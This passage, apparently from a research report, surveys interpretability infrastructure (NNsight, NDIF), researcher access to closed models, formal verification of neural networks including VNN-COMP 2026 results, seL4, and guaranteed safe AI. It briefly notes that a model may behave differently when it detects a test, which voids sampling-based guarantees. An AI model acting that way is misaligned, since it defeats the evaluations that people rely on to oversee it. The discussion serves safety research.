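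The rewrite depended on small donations. Bryce Meyer, then the main maintainer, asked for $13,000 on the funding website Manifund to pay himself and a colleague for two months' work, and Nanda funded the two months. A commenter there counted over 500 public code repositories that relied on the library, including some from the safety organisations METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research. Meyer later found funding for full-time development, and software engineer Jonah Larson took over as primary maintainer in February 2026.

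NNsight, from a team at Northeastern University, works on any model written in PyTorch, a widely used programming library for neural networks. It separates the experiment from the machine that runs the model. In the original design, NNsight turns the researcher's code into an intervention graph, which records each operation and where it reads from and writes to the model. An experiment can't use an activation to change an earlier step that the activation depends on, but otherwise it can do almost anything PyTorch allows. In one example, three lines of code activate three neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which changes the model's output from "truth" to "lie". The current version runs the researcher's code more directly, in a process that waits until the model reaches each point the code needs to access. It can also run on top of vLLM, a fast serving program, so researchers can use vLLM and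 still access the model's internals.

Because the experiment is separate from the model, a researcher can send it to a remote machine that already has the model in memory. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) provides such machines. The Northeastern team runs it with the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. NDIF keeps one copy of each model and lets many researchers experiment on it at once. When a model is split across chips, NDIF sends the whole experiment to every chip, and each chip applies it to its own slice of the model.

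Sharing a loaded model saves a lot of time because loading takes much longer than a typical experiment. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed both on a machine with four H100s. Patching a batch of 32 prompts in Llama 3.1 8B took about a third of a second with each of four libraries, while loading the model took between 4.5 and 21 seconds. Loading time grew roughly in proportion to model size. Anthropic's Garcon doesn't allow this sharing because its users can run any code, so each needs a separate copy of the model. Petals, which spreads a model over volunteers' computers, does allow sharing, but patching on it was much slower than on NDIF because the activations had to travel to the researcher and back.

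The US National Science Foundation announced a $9 million grant for the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). By August 2025, the foundation had committed $6.2 million for work from May 2024 to April 2028, according to HigherGov's award record, *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*. Access to NDIF is free but limited to researchers and educators with a US affiliation or a US collaborator (NDIF, *The Fabric*). Anyone can install the software on their own hardware.

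The largest models NDIF names are Llama 3.1 405B, in *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, and the DeepSeek-R1 models, in *Get Started*. The full DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters. All of these models are more than a year and a half old. NDIF's hardware may explain why it doesn't list anything larger. A copy of its home page, *Cracking open AI's black box*, lists one machine with eight H200 chips and six machines with four older A40s each. The eight H200s have 1,128 gigabytes of memory in total, enough for the 810 gigabytes of Llama 3.1 405B at 16 bits but not for the 1,400 gigabytes of Kimi K3.

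NDIF also suits short experiments better than SAE training. Downloading the 57 terabytes of activations from a single site in Gemma 2 9B would take 11 days at 60 megabytes per second, the network speed in one of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests. Training the SAE on NDIF's own chips would avoid the download but occupy chips that many other researchers share.

Neuronpedia, the website that hosts the Gemma Scope SAEs, requires no programming. Users can look up a feature, read the texts that activate it, and change its value while a model generates text. Decode Research, a small research group, maintains the site, which covers only models that already have trained SAEs or transcoders.

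The open circuit-tracing library, circuit-tracer, has the same limit. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme wrote it with Decode Research, and Anthropic announced it in May 2025. The library uses transcoders to trace the circuit behind a model's answer to a prompt and draws it as a graph that users can explore on Neuronpedia. They can then change a feature and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. The first release covered two very small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. Adding a large model requires a new set of transcoders, at the cost described in the previous section.

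### What each kind of access allows

All these tools require the researcher, or a host such as NDIF, to have the weights. With a closed model, the developer decides what outsiders can do. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) divides the possible kinds of access into five categories, according to what the researcher does with the model.

| Category | What the researcher can do | Research that depends on it |
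|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Send prompts automatically, see the probability of each possible next token, adjust how the software picks one | Most tests of behaviour |
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further, on examples, with a custom loss or with rewards | Methods for making models more honest or helpful; tests for abilities that appear only after fine-tuning |
| Inspecting | Read weights, activations, attention patterns and gradients | Probes, SAEs and the Jacobian lens; gradient-based attacks |
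| Modifying | Change weights or activations during a run | Activation patching and steering |
| Information about the model ("meta") | See training data, snapshots from training, related models of different sizes, and details of the design | Explaining why a model has an ability, and when it acquired it |

Permission to inspect a model's internals is separate from permission to modify them. A researcher can switch off part of a model and observe the effect, or train a probe on its activations, without seeing any activation values. A developer could therefore allow some interpretability research while keeping the activations hidden.

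Bucknall and Trager also examined 66 AI safety papers published between 2020 and April 2023. None of the 25 interpretability papers relied solely on an application programming interface (API), which lets outside programs send prompts to a closed model. Fourteen studied models built by the researchers' own organisation, nine studied open models, and two combined several kinds of access. Across all subjects, only one of the 18 papers by academics used a model built in-house. The sample began with papers from five AI companies and research groups, so it probably overstates how much of the field has inside access. It still shows that interpretability researchers without such access have to use open models.

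Bucknall and Trager interviewed 12 researchers, and seven, all academics, said that model access often decided whether a project went ahead. One wanted to study how models follow instructions to use letters such as x and y in place of particular words. GPT-4 could do this easily, but the open models of the time struggled, so there was little point in searching them for the mechanism behind it.

Lack of access to the largest models used to matter less to interpretability researchers, because their methods worked only on small ones. Anthropic's researchers have since applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and the Jacobian lens to commercial Claude models, and the lens needs only a few chip-hours. When methods need so little compute, outside researchers are limited more by lack of permission to access the models than by lack of chips.

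### Which models outsiders study

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months. Outside researchers who studied the best open-weight model would therefore be only slightly behind the frontier, but most have studied much weaker models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers. Among those published since February 2023, 61 percent studied models that scored below 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which random guessing scores 25 percent. Much better open-weight models were available by then, so the researchers suggest that engineering and infrastructure were also obstacles.

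The survey is from 2024, before TransformerLens covered thousands of models, so the gap may have narrowed since. Some researchers also choose small models for good reasons. Nanda argues that many important problems in the field can be solved with a small model in an online notebook, and a method has to work on a small model before anyone pays to try it on a large one. But the availability of published transcoders also influences the choice. A researcher who wants to trace circuits without training transcoders has a strong reason to use a Gemma model, even if another model would suit the safety question better.

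Even the best open-weight model is not a full substitute for a closed one of similar ability. Developers use different training data and safety training, so a finding about how Kimi K3 represents deception may not hold for Claude. Outsiders also can't use an open-weight model to find out why a particular closed model misbehaved.

### Why developers withhold weights

Developers withhold weights partly to prevent misuse and partly to protect a costly product from competitors. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune away the model's safeguards, and the developer can't take the weights back. OpenAI cited both safety and competition in 2023 when it declined to reveal even the size of GPT-4. Bucknall and Trager accept that small disclosures can spread dangerous abilities. A published model size gives competitors a target, and a strong model's outputs can help others train an imitation cheaply.

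The four-month lag weakens the misuse argument for withholding weights but doesn't defeat it. If an open-weight model soon reaches the same ability as a closed one, withholding the closed model's weights only delays misuse. The delay still gives governments and companies time to prepare, and the lag could grow. The short lag doesn't weaken the commercial reason in the same way, since even a few months' lead is worth a great deal to a company selling access to its model.

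### Research APIs, remote execution and secure facilities

Bucknall and Trager propose research APIs, which would give approved outsiders more access than paying customers get. The core features they recommend are token probabilities, a choice of sampling methods, fine-tuning, related models of different sizes, information about training, and continued access to old versions. Researchers can't reproduce a result on a model that the developer has withdrawn. The most trusted researchers would get the most sensitive access, perhaps under confidentiality agreements, which might prevent them from publishing some results. A board independent of the developer's own research could decide who qualifies.

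The list would help people who test or fine-tune models, but it doesn't include reading or changing activations. Bucknall and Trager expected this access to become important if interpretability matured. One of their interviewees thought interpretability researchers needed full access to the model's code and that nobody could yet provide this through an API.

Remote execution, which Casper and colleagues also proposed, comes closer. The developer's machines run the researcher's experiment and send back only the results. *NDIF resilient ecosystem* presents NNsight as a way to do this "without taking custody of the weights". Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues think it is technically feasible for companies to offer this for closed models, and urge them to do so. OpenMined, which builds privacy software, has proposed a variant in which outsiders write and test their code on a mock version of the system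 before the developer runs it on the real one.

A developer would still have to stop an experiment from copying out the weights. Limiting how much data leaves the machines would help a great deal. At one gigabyte a day, a model as large as Kimi K3 would take almost four years to copy, while the results of a patching experiment are only a few numbers. Hiding the model's design is harder. One researcher told Bucknall and Trager that even an interface that concealed the weights and activations would reveal the number and size of the model's parts. The developer would also have to set aside chips to run the model on slower, inspectable software, and staff to maintain it.

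Researchers could instead work at a secure facility, on machines that have no outside connection and are controlled by the developer or a trusted third party. This allows the deepest access with the least risk of a leak, but only a few people can use the facility at a time. Working on site also doesn't guarantee access to the right model. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not query the model they needed, even at OpenAI's offices. Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company.

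Bucknall and Trager suggest that an independent organisation could mediate between developers and researchers, setting common rules for access and perhaps hosting joint research. They warn that such a body could break competition law or strengthen the companies that already lead the field.

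## The computing cost of verifying neural networks

The largest open-weight models have trillions of weights, but formal verification tools run out of time on some networks with fewer than 100,000. A verification problem consists of a network f, a region X of possible inputs and a set S of acceptable outputs. The statement to prove is

f(x) is in S for every x in X.

A common test case is ACAS Xu, a prototype system for preventing collisions between unmanned aircraft. Its networks take five numbers describing an aircraft and an intruder, such as speed and course, and choose one of five pieces of advice, such as a turn or "clear of conflict". X might contain every situation in which the intruder is beyond a certain distance, and S every output that means "clear of conflict".

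### Exact solvers

Most of the arithmetic in a network is multiplying by fixed weights and adding, which is easy to reason about. The activation function that each neuron applies to the result is harder. Verification research mostly deals with the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If every neuron's input keeps the same sign throughout X, the network behaves like a single linear formula there, and linear programming, a standard method, solves the verification problem quickly. A neuron whose input can take either sign within X is undecided, and a solver may have to consider both cases.

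Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers search for values that meet a list of logical and arithmetic conditions. To verify a network, researchers write conditions that describe the network and require an input in X with an output outside S. Any solution is a counterexample, and if the solver establishes that there is no solution, the property holds. Mixed-integer solvers can answer the same question with the help of an extra variable, a, for each undecided neuron, which can only be 0 or 1. If the neuron's input z lies between l and u, with l below zero and u above it, its output y has to satisfy

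y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u × a, y ≤ z − l × (1 − a).

Setting a to 1 makes y equal to z, and setting it to 0 makes y equal to 0, so the two values of a correspond to the two cases of the ReLU.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) states that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed solution, here an input that violates the property, is easy to check by running the network on it. But for every known method of finding a solution or ruling one out, running time grows exponentially on the hardest cases. Verification is this hard because ReLU networks can compute logical operations. For example, if a and b are each 0 or 1, ReLU(a + b − 1) computes the logical "and", since it equals 1 only when both are 1. A network can therefore encode a long logical formula, and proving that its output never reaches 1 means proving that no input satisfies the formula.

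A solver that tries both cases for each of n ReLUs can face 2ⁿ sub-problems, and Katz and colleagues saw this growth in practice. Their solver, Reluplex, puts off splitting neurons into cases and only occasionally has to do it. It extends the simplex method, a standard linear programming algorithm, to let neurons temporarily break the ReLU rule, then repairs them one by one. Katz and colleagues used it to prove properties of 45 ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLUs each. Earlier specialised tools had handled only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

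### Bound propagation and branch and bound

A proof often doesn't need the exact limits of a network's output. Bound propagation computes a range that is certain to contain the output, and if the whole range lies in S, the property holds. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, works out the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron, layer by layer. For example, let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

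f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Suppose we want to prove that f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is at most 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. This is true because f(x) is the absolute value of x, which never exceeds 1. Interval arithmetic bounds each term separately between 0 and 1, then adds the upper bounds to get 2, so the proof fails. The method doesn't account for both terms depending on the same x, which means they can't both be 1.

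Splitting the region at x = 0 solves the problem:

- For x from 0 to 1, ReLU(x) is at most 1 and ReLU(−x) is 0, so f is at most 1.
- For x from −1 to 0, ReLU(x) is 0 and ReLU(−x) is at most 1, so f is at most 1.

The two halves cover the whole region, which completes the proof. Branch and bound automates this procedure. The program bounds the output over the whole region. If the bound is too loose, it splits the region at an input value or an undecided neuron. It then bounds each part, drops the parts it has proved and keeps splitting the others. It stops when no parts are left, it finds a counterexample or time runs out.

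The number of parts can double with each round of splitting. Suppose the program has to verify that the sum of f over k separate inputs, each between −1 and 1, is at most k + 0.5. The true maximum is k, so the property holds. Interval arithmetic bounds f by 1 for each input that the program has split and by 2 for each input that it hasn't. A part with even one unsplit input gets a bound of at least k + 1, which is too high to prove the property, so the program has to split all k inputs and ends up with 2ᵏ parts. That is 1,024 parts for 10 inputs and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300. The same count applies to any k undecided neurons if the bounds are too loose until the program has settled every one of them.

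Tighter bounds can make splitting unnecessary. A program can carry linear formulas in x through the network instead of plain ranges. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2, and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When the program adds these two bounds, the x cancels and leaves 1, which proves the property without splitting. The version with k inputs also takes only one pass. But each line is looser than the ReLU it replaces, and the gaps accumulate over many layers. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) says that such methods work well in practice but can fail badly when their approximations are too loose. Since the problem is NP-complete, few researchers expect any bounding method to avoid exponential splitting on every network.

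### Verification on graphics processors

Carrying bounds through a layer mostly involves multiplying matrices, as does training a network, so verifiers can use the same graphics processors (GPUs) and software. They can also bound many parts of a region in one batch, which suits GPUs much better than solving a separate linear programming problem for each part.

Alpha-beta-CROWN, a verifier developed by a team led from the University of Illinois, works this way. Alpha and beta are two sets of numbers that it adjusts to tighten its bounds. To bound an undecided ReLU from below, it can use any line αz with α between 0 and 1, and it picks α by gradient ascent, much as training picks weights. After a split, it adds the new constraint, for example that z is positive in this part of the region, to the calculation with a multiplier, β. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) proves that any β of zero or more gives a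 valid bound, so the program can also tune β by gradients and doesn't need a linear programming solver. The method also gives a usable bound if stopped early. For smaller networks, alpha-beta-CROWN still calls a mixed-integer solver, and some problems require a licence for Gurobi, a commercial solver.

GPUs divide the running time by a large constant, but it still grows exponentially. In the example with k inputs, a thousand times as much compute would allow only about ten more inputs in the same time.

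### Results of the 2026 competition

Researchers compare verifiers each year in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 benchmarks, which are sets of related problems. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 tools and 30 benchmarks, 24 of them in the main track.

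The organisers ran every tool on rented Amazon computers that cost about the same. Ten of the 13 tools used a machine with one Nvidia A10G GPU, which has 24 gigabytes of memory, a twelfth of what a Rubin chip has. The other three used a machine with many ordinary processor cores and no GPU, and none of them finished higher than ninth. In the main track, the average time limit per problem ranged from 20 seconds to 20 minutes across benchmarks.

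Alpha-beta-CROWN came first, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Nearly a third of the problems concerned tiny sentence classifiers, and it solved 91 percent of the rest. The table gives its results on six of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Average time limit | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
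| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 2 minutes | 186 of 186 |
| Small vision transformers (ViT) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Road signs | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 8 minutes | 36 of 45 |
| Photographs (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 100 seconds | 177 of 200 |
| Photographs (VGGNet-16) | 138 million | 20 minutes | 18 of 18 |

Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. Alpha-beta-CROWN easily handled the largest network in the competition, VGGNet-16, probably because some of its problems allow changes to only one or a few pixels, which leaves most neurons decided. On the much smaller road-sign networks, all 36 solutions were counterexamples, and no tool proved any property. Another benchmark, ReluSplitter, tests the effect of undecided neurons directly by rewriting a network to compute the same function with more of them, which makes the same property harder to prove.

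Verification has become much faster since Reluplex. Some of the original ACAS Xu proofs took days or never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems, taking at most two minutes per problem and often only a few seconds.

But more accurate networks can be harder to verify. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, trained six image classifiers with methods meant to make proofs easier. He then ran alpha-beta-CROWN on 60,000 problems with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. It timed out on 2,994 of them, using about 830 hours of computing without reaching an answer. Widening one of the networks raised its accuracy on ordinary images from 83.5 to 85.4 percent, but it also more than doubled the timeouts and lowered the share of images with a proven correct label from 66 to 60 percent. Kaulen describes complete verification as a major computational bottleneck for this kind of research.

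Eight of the 13 verification tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, although alpha-beta-CROWN did so only once. The organisers hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check. Writing a verifier may be getting easier. Vibecheck, which came second, solved 3,108 problems without a recorded error, and its developers had Anthropic's Claude write it over two months.

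### Transformers

None of these problems requires a proof about a full language model. The ViT benchmark comes closer than most because it uses transformers, the type of network behind language models. Transformers are hard to verify because their attention mechanism multiplies activations by each other. An ordinary layer multiplies uncertain values only by fixed weights, but in attention both factors can vary, so the range of possible products widens quickly.

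The alpha-beta-CROWN team designed the benchmark with small, simplified networks so that verifiers might be able to handle them. The networks have two or three layers and label only about 60 percent of ordinary images correctly. Verifiers try to prove that no change of 1/255 in the pixels, the smallest step in a standard image file, alters the label. Alpha-beta-CROWN proved this for 123 of 200 images. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but some may be wrong. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and this benchmark may not reveal false proofs because the team had removed nearly all images with a counterexample.

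Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 20,000 times as many as VGGNet-16 and 37 million times as many as the larger ViT network. Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a September 2026 paper that works towards bounds for large GPT models, but the competition had no problems of this kind.

### Proofs built from interpretability

Researchers who understand how a network reaches its answers may be able to prove that it is right on whole groups of inputs without checking each one. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 tiny transformers, each with one layer and about 8,300 parameters. The networks take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, with an average accuracy of 99.9 percent. The aim was to prove a minimum accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs.

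Gross and colleagues first worked out the method the networks had learned. A network gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number one smaller, so the largest dominates, and the network copies it to the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The researchers then wrote 102 proof strategies that use this knowledge to different degrees, and measured each proof's length by the FLOP needed to carry it out.

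| Proof | What the proof checks | Length (FLOP) | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Every input | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | Only inputs with at most three different numbers, in the worst order | 3.4 × 10⁷ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | Still fewer cases, with the worst assumed about groups of small numbers | 2.1 × 10⁶ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof is about four million times shorter than brute force and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. Its advantage grows with input length. By the paper's formulas, with ten numbers instead of four, the cubic proof would take about 2 × 10⁸ FLOP and brute force would take roughly 2 × 10²⁵, about twice the compute that DeepSeek used to train its 1.6-trillion-parameter model.

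Shortening the proof further reduces the accuracy it can guarantee by much more. Each shortcut replaces part of the network with a simpler description, and the proof must allow for the worst possible effect of what the description leaves out. Bounds were tighter for networks that matched the description more closely. Without one of the mathematical tricks that limit this reduction, the sub-cubic proof guarantees an accuracy of only 35 percent, and some other variants guarantee almost nothing.

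This loss could be much worse in deep networks. What an explanation leaves out looks like random noise. In practice, errors from different parts of a network tend not to reinforce each other, but researchers who don't know why have to assume that they do. When Gross and colleagues simplified three tables of weights separately and combined the worst cases, the resulting limit on error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error. They suspect that the small size of such errors often has no short explanation that a person could understand. If so, better interpretability research would not be enough to extend their method to large models.

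Compact proofs may still be useful for judging interpretability research. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents them as a way to grade an explanation of a network, because an accurate explanation should give a tight bound and a simple one should give a short proof.

### Whether more compute would close the gap

The results so far come from very little compute. If all 13 tools had used every second allowed on every benchmark, one full run of the 2026 competition would have taken about 1,900 machine-hours. One rack of 72 Rubin chips supplies the same number of chip-hours in 27 hours. Even so, the organisers found it expensive to run every submission on rented machines. Two companies paid for the computing, and the organisers published their evaluation platform partly so that teams could test tools on their own servers. A frontier laboratory could afford thousands of times as much compute,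 which would probably let the tools solve some of the problems that now time out, particularly on small and medium-sized networks.

One pass of interval arithmetic takes about twice the computation of ordinary inference, so even a small group could afford to run it on a frontier language model such as Kimi K3. But the ranges would widen through the model's 93 layers and almost certainly end up too loose to prove anything useful. Splitting would tighten them but bring back the exponential growth, in a network where vastly more neurons could be undecided.

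Developers could instead train models to be easier to verify, as Kaulen did, but this makes them less accurate. Ordinary networks exceed 95 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, while Kaulen's networks trained for pixel changes of up to 8/255 reached about 57 percent. A company is unlikely to accept a comparable loss in a product.

Even with unlimited compute, researchers would also need to define what to prove. The designers of an aircraft controller can specify when it should advise a turn, so their main obstacle is running time. The theorems of Gross and colleagues can use any score that researchers can define formally, such as accuracy, but there is no accepted formula for a language model's honesty. For most safety questions about language models, the lack of a formal property is therefore a more basic limit than running time, though exponential growth in running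 time would still be an obstacle if someone found one.

### Probabilistic and partial guarantees

Some researchers aim for less than a proof about every input. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions about unexplained errors with estimates of how those errors typically combine. This might keep the errors from growing too large, but the result would no longer be a strict guarantee.

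Others rely on sampling. NNV, a verifier from Vanderbilt University, includes a method based on conformal prediction, which uses a sample of a network's outputs to set limits that new outputs will probably fall within. NNV's developers say this method handles large networks and inputs better but gives only probabilistic guarantees. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) applies probabilistic model checking to text generated by language models.

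A simple calculation shows why sampling is attractive. If a model produces no failures on n randomly drawn prompts, a tester can claim that its failure rate is below p, with a chance of at most δ of seeing such a clean result if the claim is false, as long as

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / p.

Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million, with a δ of 1 percent, requires an n of about 4.6 million, whatever the size of the model. Running Kimi K3 on that many prompts, with 1,000 tokens for each prompt and its answer together, would take about 10²¹ FLOP, or 38 chip-hours on Rubin chips at the speed assumed earlier. Real runs would take longer because generating text uses chips inefficiently, but a university could still pay for them.

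The guarantee holds only for prompts drawn in the same way as the sample. It doesn't cover an attacker who searches for the one prompt in a billion that works, or a model that behaves differently when it detects a test. The tester also needs an automatic way to recognise failures, which still requires a precise definition of bad behaviour.

Researchers can also keep strict proofs but apply them to fewer inputs or to a smaller part of the system. Kaulen's certified image classifiers come with proofs for only some images. The safeNLP benchmark is based on a proposal to verify a small classifier that screens the inputs of a larger language system. One of its classifiers is meant to recognise when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot. A separate language model turns each sentence and its paraphrases into points, each given by 30 numbers. The verifier must prove that the classifier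 gives the right answer everywhere in a box drawn around those points.

Alpha-beta-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems within 20 seconds each, but for 662 of them it found a counterexample. Even a successful proof covers only the 4,000-parameter classifier. The guarantee doesn't extend to paraphrases that the language model places outside the box, or to anything the larger system does with a sentence after the filter lets it through.

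## Specifications, machine-checked proofs and the labour they need

Developers can also formally verify what surrounds a neural network, such as the operating system it runs on, the code it writes or the plans it proposes. A person who understands an ordinary program can often write one proof that covers all its inputs, so running time is less of an obstacle than it is for neural-network verifiers. The constraint has instead been a shortage of people who can write the proofs.

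### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Isabelle and Lean are two of the best known. Suppose a user wants to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even. The user defines an even number as one that equals 2k for some whole number k, and then argues as follows:

1. a and b are even, so a = 2j and b = 2k for some whole numbers j and k.
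2. Therefore a + b = 2j + 2k = 2(j + k).
3. j + k is a whole number, so a + b is even.

Users rarely spell out every detail of a proof. Commands called tactics do routine work, such as the algebra in step 2, and expand the user's script into a long chain of elementary steps. A small program, the kernel, checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. Users have to trust the kernel, but they don't have to trust the tactics or a language model that writes proofs, because the kernel rejects any faulty proof these produce. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) notes that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for such a checker.

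Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. For a 20-step proof with ten plausible moves at each step, the kernel checks 20 steps, while there are 10²⁰ possible sequences in a blind search. Experts avoid most of the dead ends, but they take years to train.

### The seL4 kernel

The best-known example of the labour involved is the verification of seL4, an operating-system kernel. This kind of kernel controls every other program's access to memory and hardware, so a flaw in it can break the isolation that a sandbox depends on.

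The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it. The group verified 7,500 lines of the C with about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, or nearly 27 lines of proof for each line of code. The project took about 25 person-years. About 12 of those went into the kernel proof, and much of the rest went into tools and libraries. At the kernel proof's rate, a program of a million lines would take 1,600 person-years, even if the effort grew no faster than the code.

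In *verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), seL4 researcher Gernot Heiser, who blogs as microkerneldude, attributes the high cost of verification mainly to labour. He estimates that seL4 still cost much less than traditional high-assurance software, and only two to three times as much as software without such assurance. By then, seL4's proof had grown to a quarter of a million lines.

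The proof doesn't cover the assembly code or the code that starts the system, and it assumes the hardware works as described. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the chips.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, want to use formal guarantees to control AI systems much more capable than today's. They call the approach guaranteed safe AI. ARIA, a British government research funder, supports work on it through its Safeguarded AI programme.

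The approach has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. In a simple version, the AI proposes an action, which is carried out only if the verifier approves it. The developer can therefore have a guarantee about the action without understanding the network that proposed it.

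One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The world model relates DNA sequences to disease, the specification rules out sequences that could help someone make a pathogen, and the verifier checks that the risk from each order stays below a set limit. They also suggest a simpler goal, a machine that provably can't make certain known pathogens. If the specification is just a list of forbidden sequences, the proof needs hardly any biology, but the machine would still make any dangerous sequence that isn't on the list.

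The table shows which tools already exist for each part of the approach.

| Part | What developers can build now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Hand-written models for aircraft and car controllers; simulators of epidemics and particle physics | An accurate model of people, economies or ecosystems that experts can also audit |
| Safety specification | Rules for narrow tasks, such as avoiding collisions or keeping a machine within safe limits | An accepted formal definition of harm or truthfulness |
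| Verifier | Proof assistants, automatic provers for software and tools for small neural networks | An affordable way to prove strong properties of a general-purpose AI system |

Dalrymple and colleagues rank possible versions of each part by how much safety they would provide. Their scale for verifiers runs from 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to 10 (a proof short enough for people to read), and they want at least level 8. At that level, developers know what share of the possible situations a test covers. Ordinary testing and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, rank lower.

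Proponents of formal verification expect it to save money over time. A developer has to repeat thorough tests for each new model, but can reuse specifications and verification methods at a much lower cost per model. This would reduce the temptation to cut corners, though somebody would first have to pay for the tools that are still missing.

### Objections about harm and the physical world

Dalrymple and colleagues discuss at length why harm is difficult to specify. Suppose a developer wants to prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice causes harm depends on who follows it and in what circumstances, so the proof needs a very detailed world model. The developer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but nobody can reliably extract a model's beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm. The developer could use something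 easier to measure, such as the number of hospital visits, as a proxy for harm, but a capable system might reduce hospital visits without making anyone healthier.

They offer several replies. Researchers have proposed formal definitions of harm based on cause and effect. A specification can also be stricter than necessary, for example by forbidding an AI system from having any incentive to influence the outside world. The behaviour of a whole system is sometimes easier to specify than that of its parts. For example, engineers can define what it means for a car to avoid a collision even if they can't define what a pedestrian looks like in pixels.

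They also argue that most other approaches to AI safety need a formal objective too. This reply is weaker, because auditors can already ask people to judge a chatbot's answers one at a time without defining harm in advance, though this gives much less assurance than a proof.

Critics also doubt that anyone can model the physical world accurately enough, because it is complex and often chaotic. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and the verifier proves that a plan is safe for n steps. The plan should then be safe in reality with a probability of at least

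(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million, the guarantee is 99.9 percent for a thousand steps but only 37 percent for a million. Keeping it at 99 percent for a million steps requires an ε of about one in a hundred million. Engineers might be able to justify such a figure for a machine part, but it is hard to see how anyone could justify it for a model of society.

People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest including in the model a range of things a person might do, and having the verifier prove the plan safe for all of them. This avoids having to predict behaviour, but the wider the range, the fewer useful plans will pass.

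They also reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans must be able to predict the world well, so a sufficiently accurate world model must be possible. But the AI's own model might not be interpretable, and they acknowledge that accuracy and interpretability may conflict. A dangerous plan also needs only one route that works, while a safety proof has to cover every action the system might take. They argue more convincingly that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit, so regulators and outside experts can challenge them.

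Progress has been fastest on the verifier. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that strong guarantees of even fairly simple software properties required highly specialised labour. They proposed training AI systems to do this work and limiting them to mathematics and computer science so that they would learn little about the rest of the world. Companies have since automated much of the work with general-purpose models.

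### AI provers and the cost of a proof

An AI prover is a language model, or a system built around one, that writes proofs for a proof assistant or a similar tool to check. It replaces expert labour with inference. A developer can run the model many times and keep whichever proof passes, and nobody has to read the failed attempts. But checking many attempts can be expensive. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) reports that Harmonic, an AI company, used half a million processors to run Lean for its work on the International Mathematical Olympiad.

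Much of the research on code uses Dafny, a programming language, or Verus, a tool for programs written in Rust. Programmers write the specification next to the code as conditions the output must meet, and an SMT solver tries to complete the proof. The solver usually needs hints, the most important of which is the loop invariant, a statement that stays true each time the program repeats a loop.

Someone has to think of an invariant before the solver can check it. For example, a program can reverse the digits of 123 by moving the last digit of one number to the end of another on each pass, so the pair goes from (123, 0) to (12, 3), (1, 32) and (0, 321). The invariant is that moving the remaining digits across always ends at 321. It holds at the start and each pass preserves it, so when the first number reaches zero, the second must be the answer.

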